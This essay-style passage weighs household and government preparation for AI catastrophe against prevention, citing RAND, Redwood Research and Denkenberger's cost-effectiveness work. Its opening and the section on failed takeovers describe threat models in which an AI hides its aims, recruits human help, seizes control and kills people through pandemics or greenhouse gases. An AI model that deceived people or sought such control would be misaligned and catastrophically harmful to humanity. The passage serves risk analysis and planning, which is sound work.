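Vermeer's team examined how an AI could kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also release a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which could make the whole planet too hot to live on.

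According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep itself running without humans afterwards. He thinks an AI could plausibly meet all four conditions, but that causing extinction would still be immensely difficult.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had won control could search for survivors over centuries, while a submarine has to resupply after a few months. This is a strong objection to counting people who survive the first attack as safe, and it explains why a better bunker might only keep them alive for longer.

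The claim that no shelter helps against a superior enemy is thus true if the AI is trying to kill people, can find them and stays in control. It is also true if the AI is indifferent to people but destroys the places where they can live. It is false if other people or rival AI systems defeat the AI. Many Jews survived the Nazis by hiding until Allied armies defeated Germany, though they had no chance of defeating it themselves.

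Failed takeovers are therefore the cases to prepare for. Redwood Research expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would be less likely to win otherwise. Redwood also suggests that failed attempts might kill many people, for instance through a pandemic. In that case, the household advice would be the same as for any other pandemic, and people might need it before anyone knew an AI was responsible.

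Efforts to stop a rogue AI could themselves cause a disaster. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered ways to stop one that had spread around the world, such as shutting down the internet or exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. Either could leave households unable to make electronic payments, and the nuclear explosions could also cut off their electricity, perhaps for a long time. A family with water, medicine and cash would cope somewhat better, though these supplies wouldn't protect them from the AI itself.

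### Between normal life and extinction

Norman's case for preparing only for the "messy middle" is nearly true by definition, because the middle is defined roughly as the cases where preparation helps. Whether such preparation is worthwhile depends on how likely those cases are and how much a few supplies would help in them. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* argues that war, unrest and broken supply chains are more likely than an attempt to kill everyone. It also argues that even an AI that wanted power would only need to control or destroy people's institutions and infrastructure.

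Preparing lowers a person's overall risk of death by the chance of a middle scenario times the reduction in risk if it happens. If these are 20% and half a percentage point, the overall risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The British government values preventing one death on the roads at roughly £2 million. At that rate the preparation is worth about £2,000, well above the few hundred pounds that Norman suggests spending. If the chance of a middle scenario is only 2%, the benefit falls to £200, and it is much less clear that preparing is worth the money.

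Preparation can also be of some use both if life goes on as normal and if humanity eventually goes extinct. Supplies have some value even without a catastrophe, because storms and power cuts still happen. Years of cyberattacks or war may precede extinction, and the same supplies could extend people's lives during that time, although they would not prevent extinction.

Uncertainty about the scenario strengthens the case for cheap supplies that are useful in many emergencies, such as water. A respirator is valuable mainly in a pandemic, though it also filters smoke and dust. A remote house might protect a family from riots and fallout, but it could also leave them far from a hospital and dependent on fuel. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* compares preparing to a dying patient having their body frozen in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. The patient may have nothing to lose,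 but someone who spends their savings on a boat will have wasted them if it turns out to be useless.

### Preparing, preventing and planning by governments

Krueger objects that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He is right that other preparations would be meaningless if everyone died. But even if extinction were more likely than not, there would still be a large chance of an outcome in which a respirator or stored insulin saves someone's life.

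Preparing conflicts least with prevention for people who could contribute little to AI safety anyway. If each of Britain's roughly 28 million households spent £300 on preparing, the total would be £8.4 billion, far more than governments and charities spend on AI safety, but hardly any of that money would otherwise have gone to safety research. Researchers and campaigners would mainly lose time. A week spent on supplies every few years would take very little of it, while a year spent building a bunker would be a serious loss.

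Preparation might also support prevention. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* reports that people didn't take warnings about AI seriously, often because they thought anyone who believed the warnings would behave differently. Visible preparation could make the warnings more convincing, but it could also make the person giving them look eccentric, or falsely reassure people, as opponents of the nuclear manuals feared. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is strongest.

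Denkenberger and colleagues have compared larger preparations with AI safety research. In one version of their model, based partly on a survey of experts in global catastrophes, they were about 84% confident that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on emergency foods would do more good for the long-term future than a dollar spent on AI safety. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50 to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a world without industry would be better value than spending on AI safety. They still concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

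These conclusions are compatible because the first few million dollars in a neglected field usually achieve more than later ones. The calculations depend on guesses about how often civilisation would fail to recover, and some of the researchers work for an organisation that promotes emergency food. AI has also advanced a lot since 2022. The results don't apply to storing food at home. They are a reason to fund some emergency food research, but weak evidence for how to divide the money now.

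Governments can protect people who never read a guide. In the blackout example, suppose the electricity company keeps manual controls and spare equipment, and this lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000. It would save 10,000,000 × 0.00005 = 500 lives. Each person's risk falls by only half as much as with the guide, but ten times as many lives are saved because the equipment protects everybody instead of an extra 5%.

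RAND (2024) assessed the risks from AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change to help FEMA plan. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on its research into AGI, argues that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before one arrives. It also raises the question of which investments would be worthwhile even if a new risk never appeared. Vermeer's suggestions include better monitoring for pandemics, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases. All of these would also reduce other risks, and none requires knowing whether an AI will ever try to kill anyone.

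Some people no longer see planning for disasters as giving up on preventing them. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a speaker from the AI safety field recalls thinking in 2016 that every AI disaster could be avoided, and says this now sounds naive. Even with government plans, households would need to do some things for themselves. A health service can stockpile respirators, for example, but they will be of little use to people infected before they arrive.
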